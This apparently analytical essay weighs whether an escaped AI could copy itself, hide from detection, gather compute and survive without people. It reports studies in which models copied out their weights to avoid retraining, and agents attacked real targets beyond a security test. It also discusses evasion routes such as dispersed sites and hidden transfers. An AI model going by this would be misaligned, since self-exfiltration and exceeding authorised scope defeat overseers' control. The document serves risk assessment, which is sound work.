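The objection about planted flaws is much weaker now that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has reported, in December, that two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off took over a better-secured simulated network in every completed run, with no deliberately planted way in. But nobody was defending that network either. A person who watches for trouble and can disconnect a machine or change the passwords changes the problem more than better network security does, and no published replication test has included such a person.

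A realistic test of whether an AI system can spread through real networks against human opposition may never happen, because somebody would have to let the system try. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may be unable to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities in general, so the lack of such evidence doesn't show that an ability is missing. That's true, although it isn't a reason to conclude that the ability is present. Evidence about survival against active opposition will probably remain indirect until there is an accident.

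### Smaller models, and copies that change

Two later pieces of work ask how small a self-copying model could be and whether it could adapt as it spread.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked at cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes. They found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with only nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware it tried. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their usual rate. They think a population of such copies might take days to double but would have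 no central point that anyone could switch off.

This is only partly consistent with Palisade's result, in which a 27-billion-parameter model had already completed every step. Palisade's model probably had an easier task, because it had a data-centre chip to run on and a second agent to take over the copying.

The computer scientist Arend Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that copies of a weight file are exact. A virus changes as it spreads, and the versions that do best leave the most descendants. Identical copies of a model can't evolve this way. They can still change their tactics or write new programs, as any capable agent can, but the underlying model stays the same.

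To get inherited variation, a model would have to train its successor. Hintze asked a range of models to write a short program that trains a new network to reproduce the same program, so that the cycle can repeat. Five of nine leading models produced one that worked for at least two generations. The networks were tiny. The first had about 1.2 million parameters, around two million times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Hintze tried the idea on a real but very small language model, the new model acquired only part of the original's knowledge, and training it took billions of tokens and days of chip time. He considers this technically and economically infeasible for a large model for now, so an escaped AI would presumably copy its own file instead.

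### Would they try without being told?

Researchers usually test whether a model is inclined to copy itself by giving it a reason to do so and watching what it does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes one such test, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automatic process keeps shutting parts of it down. Copying itself would help the agent do this job, so it might make copies without any wish to survive.

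Air and colleagues describe an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. In another study they cite, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they were about to be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

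These figures are hard to apply to ordinary use because the researchers chose conditions that would bring out the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues note that the related deceptive behaviour in the Claude 3 Opus study fell substantially when the model wasn't given explicit information about the threat to its values. They also think role-playing or simply following instructions could explain some of the results. A system given a story about an AI facing deletion may continue it the way such stories usually go, though this would make little difference to people trying to recover the weights.

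The best evidence on the other side is that AI systems have become better at copying themselves without becoming more inclined to try. According to Air and colleagues, the success rate AISI measured on self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts. They doubt that current systems have a lasting motive to replicate, but expect one to become more likely as developers train agents to pursue longer-term goals.

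Some evidence from 2026 seems to weaken that reassurance, though it concerns rule-breaking in general more than self-copying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) refers to several incidents in which models attacked real targets after researchers had asked them only to complete a security test. One was the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, described in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports on an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of Claude had conflicting instructions for rewriting the same software. The copies used self-replicating malware against one another. The malware was an ordinary program, so the models weren't spreading their own weights, but the experiment suggests that an agent may use self-copying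 tools to win a dispute about a programming job, even when it isn't trying to escape.

Anthropic and OpenAI reduced the role of autonomous replication in their safety rules over much the same period in which models became good at it. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy first made replication a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer holds up a release.

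### Has it happened outside a test?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI system copying itself. The closest reports lack the essential step, in which a model gets its own weights onto an outside machine and running there.

Scientists linked with Alibaba said an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining could bring in money, but the account describes no copying. In September 2026, after a report on AI agents posting on public websites, volunteers calling themselves Swarmchasers looked for more such activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) says they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the material has no independent confirmation. Even a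 genuine post wouldn't be evidence of an escape, because an agent can post on a wiki while its model runs on its developer's chips.

The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that none has occurred, particularly for large models, whose spread Hintze thinks would be easy to detect. It is weaker evidence for small models, because apparently nobody had looked very hard before the original report. Within hours of that report, one of the volunteers was sharing new sites after telling an AI agent to search for similar posts. Most of the sites the group found still have no known company behind them.

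## Could an escaped AI hide and get enough computing power?

A few copies of an escaped AI could probably find enough computing power, and people might not notice them for a long time. A system big enough to compete with the leading AI companies almost certainly couldn't, at least with today's models and chips. People who disagree about whether an escaped AI could hide often have systems of different sizes in mind, so both sides can have good arguments about different cases.

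### How many chips there are, and who has them

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures the stock in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that does twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. According to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some were still waiting to be installed, so perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

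Most of Epoch's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they cover only specialised AI chips from the five largest designers. They also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the 16 million will reach about 42 million by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* maps 86 sites that together hold about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count. About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent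 to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

That helps anyone looking for an AI that needs a great many chips, but it helps much less if the AI needs only 32. Smaller owners hold the other 29 percent, or about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other". The smaller owners' hardware is growing even though their share is shrinking. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so even if they still held 37 percent when the year began, their 29 percent at the end was more than twice as much hardware. Barnett similarly notes that most chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is rising fast.

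Some chips are missing from the ownership records. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the rules. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat higher than those from the think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, though Epoch AI says the ranges overlap. Barnett adds that governments might keep chips in military data centres that they don't want to declare, or stockpile chips before a ban. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading ones.

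At 32 chips per copy, 660,000 smuggled H100s could run more than 20,000 copies of Kimi K3. But the owners took a legal risk to get these chips and presumably use them. The American government, and perhaps the Chinese one, doesn't know where the chips are. The owners do, and they would want to know why their chips had slowed down. Smuggling therefore helps an escaped AI mainly when the owner is content to run it or doesn't realise what it is, because the authorities then have no record that would lead them to the machine.

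### A thousand copies and a million

Two models illustrate the range of computing power an escaped AI might need. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s and costs $64 an hour to run, while a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the small model from Palisade's experiment, needs one chip and costs a dollar or two an hour. The table treats that chip as an H100.

| | H100s needed | Share of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 | Share of a possible 42 million at the end of 2026 | Rent per year |
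|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.002% | $9–18 million |
| 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 | 32,000 | 0.2% | 0.08% | $560 million |
| 1 million copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 1 million | 6% | 2% | $9–18 billion |
| 1 million copies of Kimi K3 | 32 million | 200% | 76% | $560 billion |

A thousand copies of the large model would use one in every 500 chips that were running at the end of 2025. The chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts. Cooling and everything else would roughly double that, to as much as a small city uses. This would be hard to overlook at a single site, but if the copies were spread over a thousand sites, each site would draw about 45 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a machine room.

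A million copies of the large model would have needed twice as many H100s as were running worldwide. Even on the newest chips, which run the model more efficiently, a million copies would probably need more hardware than was in operation at the end of 2025. If the AI somehow took every chip that the five biggest owners don't have, it could run about 145,000 copies.

The number of tasks that each loaded copy can handle at once is also rising. Epoch's index of how well the world's hardware serves AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing power. A thousand copies might therefore do the work of far more than a thousand people. This makes the middle rows of the table more worrying than they look from the chip counts alone, but the bottom row is no more feasible.

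The cost of renting computing power is a bigger obstacle than the share of the total supply the AI would need. Running a thousand small copies would cost as much as a medium-sized company spends on salaries. Running a thousand large ones would cost over half a billion dollars a year, and the AI would have to earn that money or take it from someone who would notice the loss.

### Malware that outlasted the clean-up

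People who expect an escaped AI to survive often point to malicious software that has outlived determined efforts to remove it. Probably the best example is Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. By January 2009, the Finnish security company F-Secure estimated that it was on almost nine million machines. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about the worm's creators, and a coalition of companies and internet bodies, the Conficker Working Group, blocked the web addresses that the creators would have used to send it commands.

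The blocking worked, and the worm's creators lost the use of their network and abandoned it, but the worm stayed on the infected computers. Microsoft still found it on 1.7 million computers in the last three months of 2011. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology, reported that nearly a million machines remained infected six years after the coalition cut the worm off. The counts used different methods, so only the general direction is reliable. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these made no visible difference. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced their old Windows XP machines.

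Conficker was contained within months but never eradicated. The people who could have removed it had little reason to, because once contained it did them no obvious harm.

Emotet was a botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control, and the group sold access to other criminals. According to the US Justice Department, it infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Police from eight countries then seized its servers in a joint operation. The infected machines took updates from those servers, so German police used the servers to send out a file that made Emotet uninstall itself in April 2021. This was about as complete a clean-up as anyone has managed, but Emotet came back that November. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 newly infected machines. The police had removed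 the software, but enough of the people who ran it were still free to rebuild it.

Conficker suggests that forgotten copies can last for years when nobody has a strong reason to look for them. Emotet is the more troubling precedent because it shows the importance of catching the operator. Every working copy of an escaped AI is potentially an operator, able to plan and start again, so missing one is more like leaving a gang member at large than leaving a laptop infected. There may also be no central server to seize.

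The comparison breaks down over size, though. Conficker took up well under a megabyte. Kimi K3's files are more than a million times larger. A worm can sit on a neglected office computer for six years because it needs almost nothing from it, and the owner never notices. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out, and few people forget that they own one. The neglected machines that kept Conficker going have no real equivalent among AI chips, at least while chips are scarce. (This could change. Companies replace their chips every few years, and old ones may end up in places where nobody watches them closely.)

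### Would anyone notice?

Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes two specialists who drew opposite conclusions from Palisade's experiment. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that we are rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, thought people would almost certainly catch such large models, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be easy to notice.

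O'Reilly's argument is strong for most networks. Over a 100-megabit-a-second line, typical of a home or small office, 100 gigabytes take more than two hours to transfer and Kimi K3 takes about a day and a half. The argument is weaker for data centres that serve AI models, which are where an escaped AI would most need to go. They handle files of this size all the time, and a fast internal link can carry 100 gigabytes in a minute or two. Whether a transfer stands out depends on the other activity there, and nobody has published measurements of how often defenders would catch one.

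The number of transfers also matters. If defenders notice one in a hundred, an AI that makes ten copies has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed. With a thousand copies, the chance is about 0.004 percent. Noticing one transfer doesn't remove the other 999 copies, but it tells people that there is something to look for. So the objection is weak against an AI that settles in a few places and stays quiet, but strong against one that keeps spreading.

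AISI's 2025 tests found that models also struggled with the checks that cloud companies make on new customers. Criminals manage to rent servers despite these checks, and newer models may do better. But bigger orders get more attention. A supplier will want to know who is asking for $560 million worth of computing a year and how they intend to pay. That customer would also have to outbid the AI companies, which say they can't get as many chips as they want. By May 2026, hourly prices for AI chips had risen by about 30 percent since the start of the year.

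An escaped AI would be easier to hide on ordinary computers than in data centres, because there are far more ordinary computers and nobody keeps a list of them. But an ordinary laptop has nowhere near enough memory for a model like Kimi K3, and splitting the model between many laptops would make it very slow. The models that do fit are currently much less capable, so they could do less while hidden. The smaller models in Zhou and Freeman's tests still struggled with the full copying sequence.

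### The distance from the leading companies

An AI that only has to keep running can ignore how much computing power anyone else has. One that wants to shape events can't, because it would be competing with companies whose own AI systems run openly, on chips that the companies have paid for. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much the five leading developers used in December 2025:

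| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Multiple of a fugitive with 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 54 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 49 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 37 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 31 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 19 |

The gap between an escaped AI and the largest AI companies would widen every year. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, an escaped AI that kept its 32,000 chips but gained no more would go from one fifty-fourth of OpenAI's total to less than one two-hundredth in a year. To keep pace, it would have to quadruple its hardware every year while hiding. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times what it would cost to run a thousand copies of Kimi K3 for the same three months.

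The five developers together used only about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the AI computing power in operation. Most of the world's AI chips were doing other work, such as recommending videos, generating images and running open-weight models for smaller companies. An escaped AI could try to use some of those chips instead of the leading companies' chips, but they are busy too, and their share of the world's total may be shrinking. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing power. Theirs quadruples every year while the world's triples, so they have about 80 percent of it within five years.

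An escaped AI could survive with less computing power than the AI companies have, just as a criminal group may last for decades with far fewer resources than the state it operates in. But this disadvantage makes it very unlikely, if not impossible, that the AI would outgrow its former owner. To do that, it would need either to get much more out of each chip than the companies can, or to take over large data centres while people kept running them, which is closer to Agent-4's strategy in *AI 2027* than to hiding.

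### Could it improve itself on scattered hardware?

An AI can improve itself in some ways with hardly any hardware. It can write itself better tools, keep notes on what has worked and rewrite its harness, all without changing its weights. It can also think for longer about each problem, which makes current models noticeably better at hard tasks. But longer thinking uses more computing power, so a shortage of chips would limit the AI's abilities to some extent. Barnett points out that if dangerous results require a lot of computing power, they may be possible only on large clusters, where monitoring is easiest.

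Changing the weights is harder, and training a more capable successor is harder still. The number of chips isn't the main problem for a fugitive AI with a thousand copies. Moonshot probably had only several thousand comparable chips when it trained Kimi K3, so the fugitive's 32,000 would be plenty. Epoch says a company with a million H100-equivalents could simultaneously train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At that rate, 32,000 would be enough to train about one.

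An escaped AI would have trouble using its chips for training because they would be in a thousand different places. During ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step. For a model of Kimi K3's size, each full set of corrections is terabytes of data, which would take more than a day to send over a 100-megabit line. Researchers are working on distributed training, which lets distant sites train one model while exchanging much less data. Barnett notes that both leading companies and small groups keep publishing results, and he counts this among the trends that could put AI development beyond governments' reach. He suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic such training produces, though a competent adversary might be able to avoid detection.

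Training also takes a lot of trial and error. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. A fugitive AI with just enough chips for one run would therefore have to get it right with very little practice, on machines it could lose whenever somebody found one, and with no chips left over to run its existing copies. It would also have to make sure that the new system shared its goals, a problem like the one its developer faced in training it. Self-improvement would still be possible, but it would be slow and would force the AI to take risks that it could avoid by staying as it was.

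Better algorithms could let an escaped AI do more with the same chips. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, 32,000 chips would do as much a year from now as 96,000 to 1.9 million do today. The AI might not have to discover the improvements itself, since much of this research is public. But the companies would have the same improvements and far more chips. Algorithmic progress could therefore make a hidden AI much more dangerous without helping it catch up with them.

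An escaped AI that doesn't improve will soon lose any lead it had. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, then about half a year after escaping from a leading company, an AI that stayed the same would be no better at hacking than a model that anyone could download, including the people looking for the escaped AI.

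## Could it survive without people?

An escaped AI in hiding depends on the people it is hiding from to run power stations, replace dead chips and deliver diesel. An obvious objection to stories in which an AI kills or disables everyone is that it would also destroy itself, because its electricity would soon fail and nobody would be around to restore it.

The objection that an escaped AI couldn't survive without people is basically right for an AI that acted today. Some copies might last for months or years on computers that kept running, but no existing machines could keep the power and chip industries going without people. The objection is much weaker against an AI that keeps people working for it, or one that waits until robots can do that work.

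Researchers at RAND arrived at the same requirement while studying a different question. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI that tried to wipe out humanity could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of that kind, and tried to prove it wrong by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The team couldn't rule out the other two, though it thought either would be immensely hard to carry out. It concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

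- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse.

The list is demanding because causing extinction is hard. An AI whose only goal was to stay in control could leave people alive and keep using them. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The need for self-sufficiency only restrains an AI that takes it into account. An AI that misjudged how long its power would last might still kill a great many people before it stopped.

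### What would fail first

No one has tested how long a modern economy would run without people, so the times below are rough guesses based on how operators normally run these systems. They assume that everyone stops work at once.

| What the AI depends on | What goes wrong without people | Rough time until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and coal power | Gas arrives as the plant burns it. Coal plants store weeks of fuel but need staff to handle it | Hours to days |
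| Nuclear power | Fuel lasts 18 to 24 months, but reactors shut themselves down when the grid becomes unstable | Days to weeks |
| Hydroelectric power | Debris builds up and parts wear out | Weeks to months, sometimes longer |
| Solar power | Panels last for decades, but the electronics that connect them fail sooner | Years |
| Backup generators | The diesel runs out | A few days |
| Cooling | Filters clog, pumps and fans wear out, water supplies stop | Days to a year or two |
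| Chips already installed | They fail one at a time | Months for the first, decades for the last |
| Chip factories | They need steady power, very pure water and constant maintenance | Hours to days |
| Mines and transport | Vehicles run out of fuel and break down | Days to weeks |

Electricity would fail first in most places. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, and when some plants drop out, others disconnect to protect themselves. But a data centre with its own solar farm and batteries wouldn't need the grid. A thousand copies of Kimi K3 would draw about 45 megawatts, which would require roughly 200 megawatts of panels, plus batteries for the night and bad weather. Solar farms of that size are common, but few have a data centre attached and enough batteries to run it around the clock. Depending on the site, the power could therefore last for days or for years.

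An escaped AI would need working cooling systems, because a chip that loses its cooling shuts down within minutes. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water from a public supply, which would stop soon after the power grid failed. Those that reuse liquid in a closed loop would last longer, until a pump failed or a pipe leaked.

Then parts start to break. While Meta was training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. If each interruption had been a permanent chip failure, about 8 percent of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a copy of Kimi K3 running on 32 chips would lose its first chip after four or five months on average. It would then need a spare that was already connected, or somebody to plug one in. A small model that needs only one chip could run for about 12 years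 on average before that chip failed.

Chip factories are the hardest item in the table to replace. They need ultrapure water, dozens of chemicals and gases, and machines from all over the world. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It seems very unlikely that any AI could run this supply chain without people in the near future.

It wouldn't need new chips soon, though. With 8 percent of the world's chips failing every year, the 42 million or so H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 would take more than 80 years to fall to the 32,000 needed for a thousand copies of Kimi K3. Even if a quarter failed every year, it would take about 25 years. Unused chips should last longer, and better algorithms might allow each chip to do more.

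Metal would be even less of a problem. A world without people would have a vast stock of scrap in cars, buildings and warehouses, so an AI could do without mines for a long time. Transport would be harder, because vehicles need fuel, roads and repairs. Without transport, the AI couldn't reach the spare chips or the scrap.

The objection that wiping out people would be suicide for an AI is stronger if it rests on ordinary maintenance than if it rests on chip factories, because the AI would run short of manual labor before chips.

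### Getting people to do the work

An AI might pay, deceive or force people into doing physical work for it. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, said he expects that superintelligent AIs would at first hire millions of people to build factories in special economic zones. The workers wouldn't need experience, because an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

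*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the RAND study, describes how an AI that had already taken control could coerce people into doing whatever it needed. The AI also wouldn't have to hurry, because people would probably never regain control.

This is the best reply to the list of dependencies, because people already do every job on it. It also works for a small escaped AI, which could pay rent like any other customer and rely on the economy for the rest.

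An AI that relies on human workers hasn't survived without people. Its workers need food, medicine, roads and some form of government, so it would have to keep much of civilisation running and couldn't use any weapon that would bring civilisation down. Each way of getting people to work also has limits. Paying them works only while people still accept money. Deception gets harder as the workforce grows, especially if the AI has already attacked someone. Using force in one country wouldn't be enough, because the chip industry alone depends on specialists in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, the United States and elsewhere.

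Workers can also strike, sabotage machines or do the job badly, which gives them some power over the AI, though perhaps not much if it can watch each of them through a phone. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply assumes that the AI is already in control, so it explains how an AI might stay in control but not how an escaped AI on a few rented servers could take control.

### What robots can do now

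The other option is to wait for robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, including more than 600,000 installed that year. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

Most industrial robots are arms that stand in one place and repeat programmed motions. Some can do this for a long time without supervision. At a plant run by the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build other robots for up to 30 days with nobody present. But people supply the parts and electricity and fix any problems that arise during the run, and the arms couldn't leave the building to repair a power line.

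Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. Estimates of shipments vary, perhaps because the sources count different kinds of machine. For 2025, the research firm Omdia estimated more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026) and its competitor IDC about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the same period (廖, 2026).

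By Counterpoint Research's count, most of these robots don't do industrial work. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing received 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots in six months. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites another firm, which put industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless "commercial" covers a wide range of uses.

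The humanoid robots that work in factories have narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from Aitu, a sewing-technology company, that pick single pieces of fabric off a pile. They succeed 97 percent of the time with one type of fabric. Aitu's general manager said they could handle individual processes but couldn't run an entire production flow without human help. The maker of another robot said it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a trial at an electronics plant.

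That is impressive, but a run of 2,283 successes can't rule out an error rate as high as one in 760 or so. A robot working at that pace all year would do 2.5 million tasks, which could mean more than 3,000 errors. When a normal factory jams, a person clears it, but without people another robot would have to, and robots are worst at handling unusual problems. The engineer Tan Dapeng (谭大鹏) names autonomy, stability and dealing with exceptions as unsolved problems in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). Even tightening a screw is difficult if the nut is slightly out of shape.

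In laboratory tests, robots are getting better at understanding what people want. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a system called Pigey succeeded in all 20 attempts at simple jobs such as putting a doll in a basket. It also succeeded in all 20 attempts when it had to work out which object the instruction meant, such as the one that a child sleeps with. An earlier system succeeded in 19 attempts of the first kind and none of the second. But these were tabletop tasks, and *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that general-purpose robots still struggle in ordinary settings, where the height of a table or the wording of an instruction may change.

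Aitu's chief executive told 潮新闻 that the company's robot works at 20 to 30 percent of human efficiency. A robot doesn't need to sleep, so at 25 percent it could do about 2,200 hours of human work in a year, roughly one full-time job. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship just over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Even if all of them worked day and night at that efficiency, they would replace fewer people than the chipmaker TSMC employs.

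An AI that waited would have more robots to use. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. If output rises steadily to that level, the world will have about 1.1 million humanoids by the end of that year, minus any that have broken. If they were capable enough, that might be enough to staff some power stations and data centres, but not nearly enough to staff a whole industrial economy.

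Waiting works better for an AI that a company supplies with robots and factories, like the one in *AI 2027*, than for an escaped AI in hiding, because the robots an escaped AI needed would belong to somebody else.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

These forecasts assume people keep building robots in the usual way. Several writers argue that production would grow much faster once AI could do all the work.

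Kokotajlo suggests converting car factories, since robots and cars need similar parts and materials. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If a tenth of that capacity made one robot in place of each car, it would produce 9 million robots a year, about 180 times the forecast for 2026. He thinks a superintelligence would learn to control existing types of robot very quickly, and that the main delay would be manufacturing them. His argument assumes that the superintelligence already exists and that its owner is rich enough to buy car factories and free to convert them, none of which applies to an AI in hiding.

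The most detailed calculation is in Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asks how quickly an economy of machines could make more machines.

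A simplified version has only one product, an all-purpose machine, and made-up numbers. Suppose that half of each year's output goes into making more machines, a tenth replaces worn-out ones, and the equipment needed is worth 0.7 of a year's output. The remaining 40 percent can all become new equipment, so the growth rate is

0.4 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.57 a year,

and the economy doubles about every 1.2 years. Binder does this for about 400 industries at once, using American government tables from 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. The table shows how his answer changes as he adds costs and delays, with factories running in shifts around the clock, as in a wartime emergency.

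| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| + the cost of robots and computing | 0.9 years |
| + more expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| + delays in building and delivery | 1.2 years |
| + people consuming part of the output | 2.2 years |

An economy without people would have nobody to feed, so the last row wouldn't apply to it. In the third part of the series, Binder also lets production methods change and gets a central estimate of four to eight months.

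The price of robots matters little compared with whether they can do the work at all. In Binder's central case, a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Aitu expects its robot to take about 18 months at Chinese wages. But even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, Binder's economy still doubles in about a year and a half on the same emergency shifts.

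*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes three stages. First, AIs direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers and the whole system doubles about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Kokotajlo suggests an upper limit similar to that last stage, pointing out that grass doubles every few weeks and algae every few hours. These examples show that physics allows fast copying, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast robots could multiply, because robots would also have to make computer chips.

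Forethought and Binder both estimate about a year for a robot economy, but both assume full automation, so their agreement isn't evidence that it will happen. Binder acknowledges that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. A commenter who cross-posted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

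Sceptics also point to particular bottlenecks. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* commented that leading-edge chip production might be hard to double every year with current technology, but didn't think this would prevent fairly fast growth overall. Energy is probably a tighter limit. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and the economy as a whole several years. Governments might also refuse to allow the build-out, but Binder doubts that they could all keep refusing, because any country that allowed it would become much richer than its neighbours.

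Binder also answers the objection that robots might be able to do only 19 tasks out of 20. He replies that production could still grow 20-fold, because the people freed from the other 19 tasks could all move to the last one. Without people, that task wouldn't get done, and if it were something like repairing a transformer, everything else would stop too. An economy that is 95 percent automated could therefore grow explosively and still be unable to survive without people.

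Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes a way to measure how close industry is to running without people. The method traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain and calculates how much goes to labour and how much to machines and other capital. If labour's share fell to nearly zero for the things needed to build power stations, robots and chips, the suicide objection would be much weaker. Even then, that tiny share could include a few indispensable workers.

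### Starting from a small base

An AI might need only one site with power, chips and some robots, rather than the whole economy. It could expand from there later. At Binder's rate of 1.2 years per doubling, a base one-thousandth the size of American industry would catch up in ten doublings, or 12 years.

However, his method assumes that everything shrinks in proportion, so that a thousandth of a chip factory makes a thousandth of the chips. In reality, a leading chip factory costs something like $20 billion and needs thousands of suppliers, and there is no small version that makes the same product. A base that lacked one essential process would stop growing altogether once it had used up its stock of whatever that process made.

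The small base does have the big advantage of inheriting everything people left behind. With decades' worth of chips and plenty of scrap metal, it could put off rebuilding the hardest parts of the supply chain while it worked on easier ones, such as batteries, motors and simple electronics. If it could do research during that time, it might find ways of making chips that don't need thousands of suppliers.

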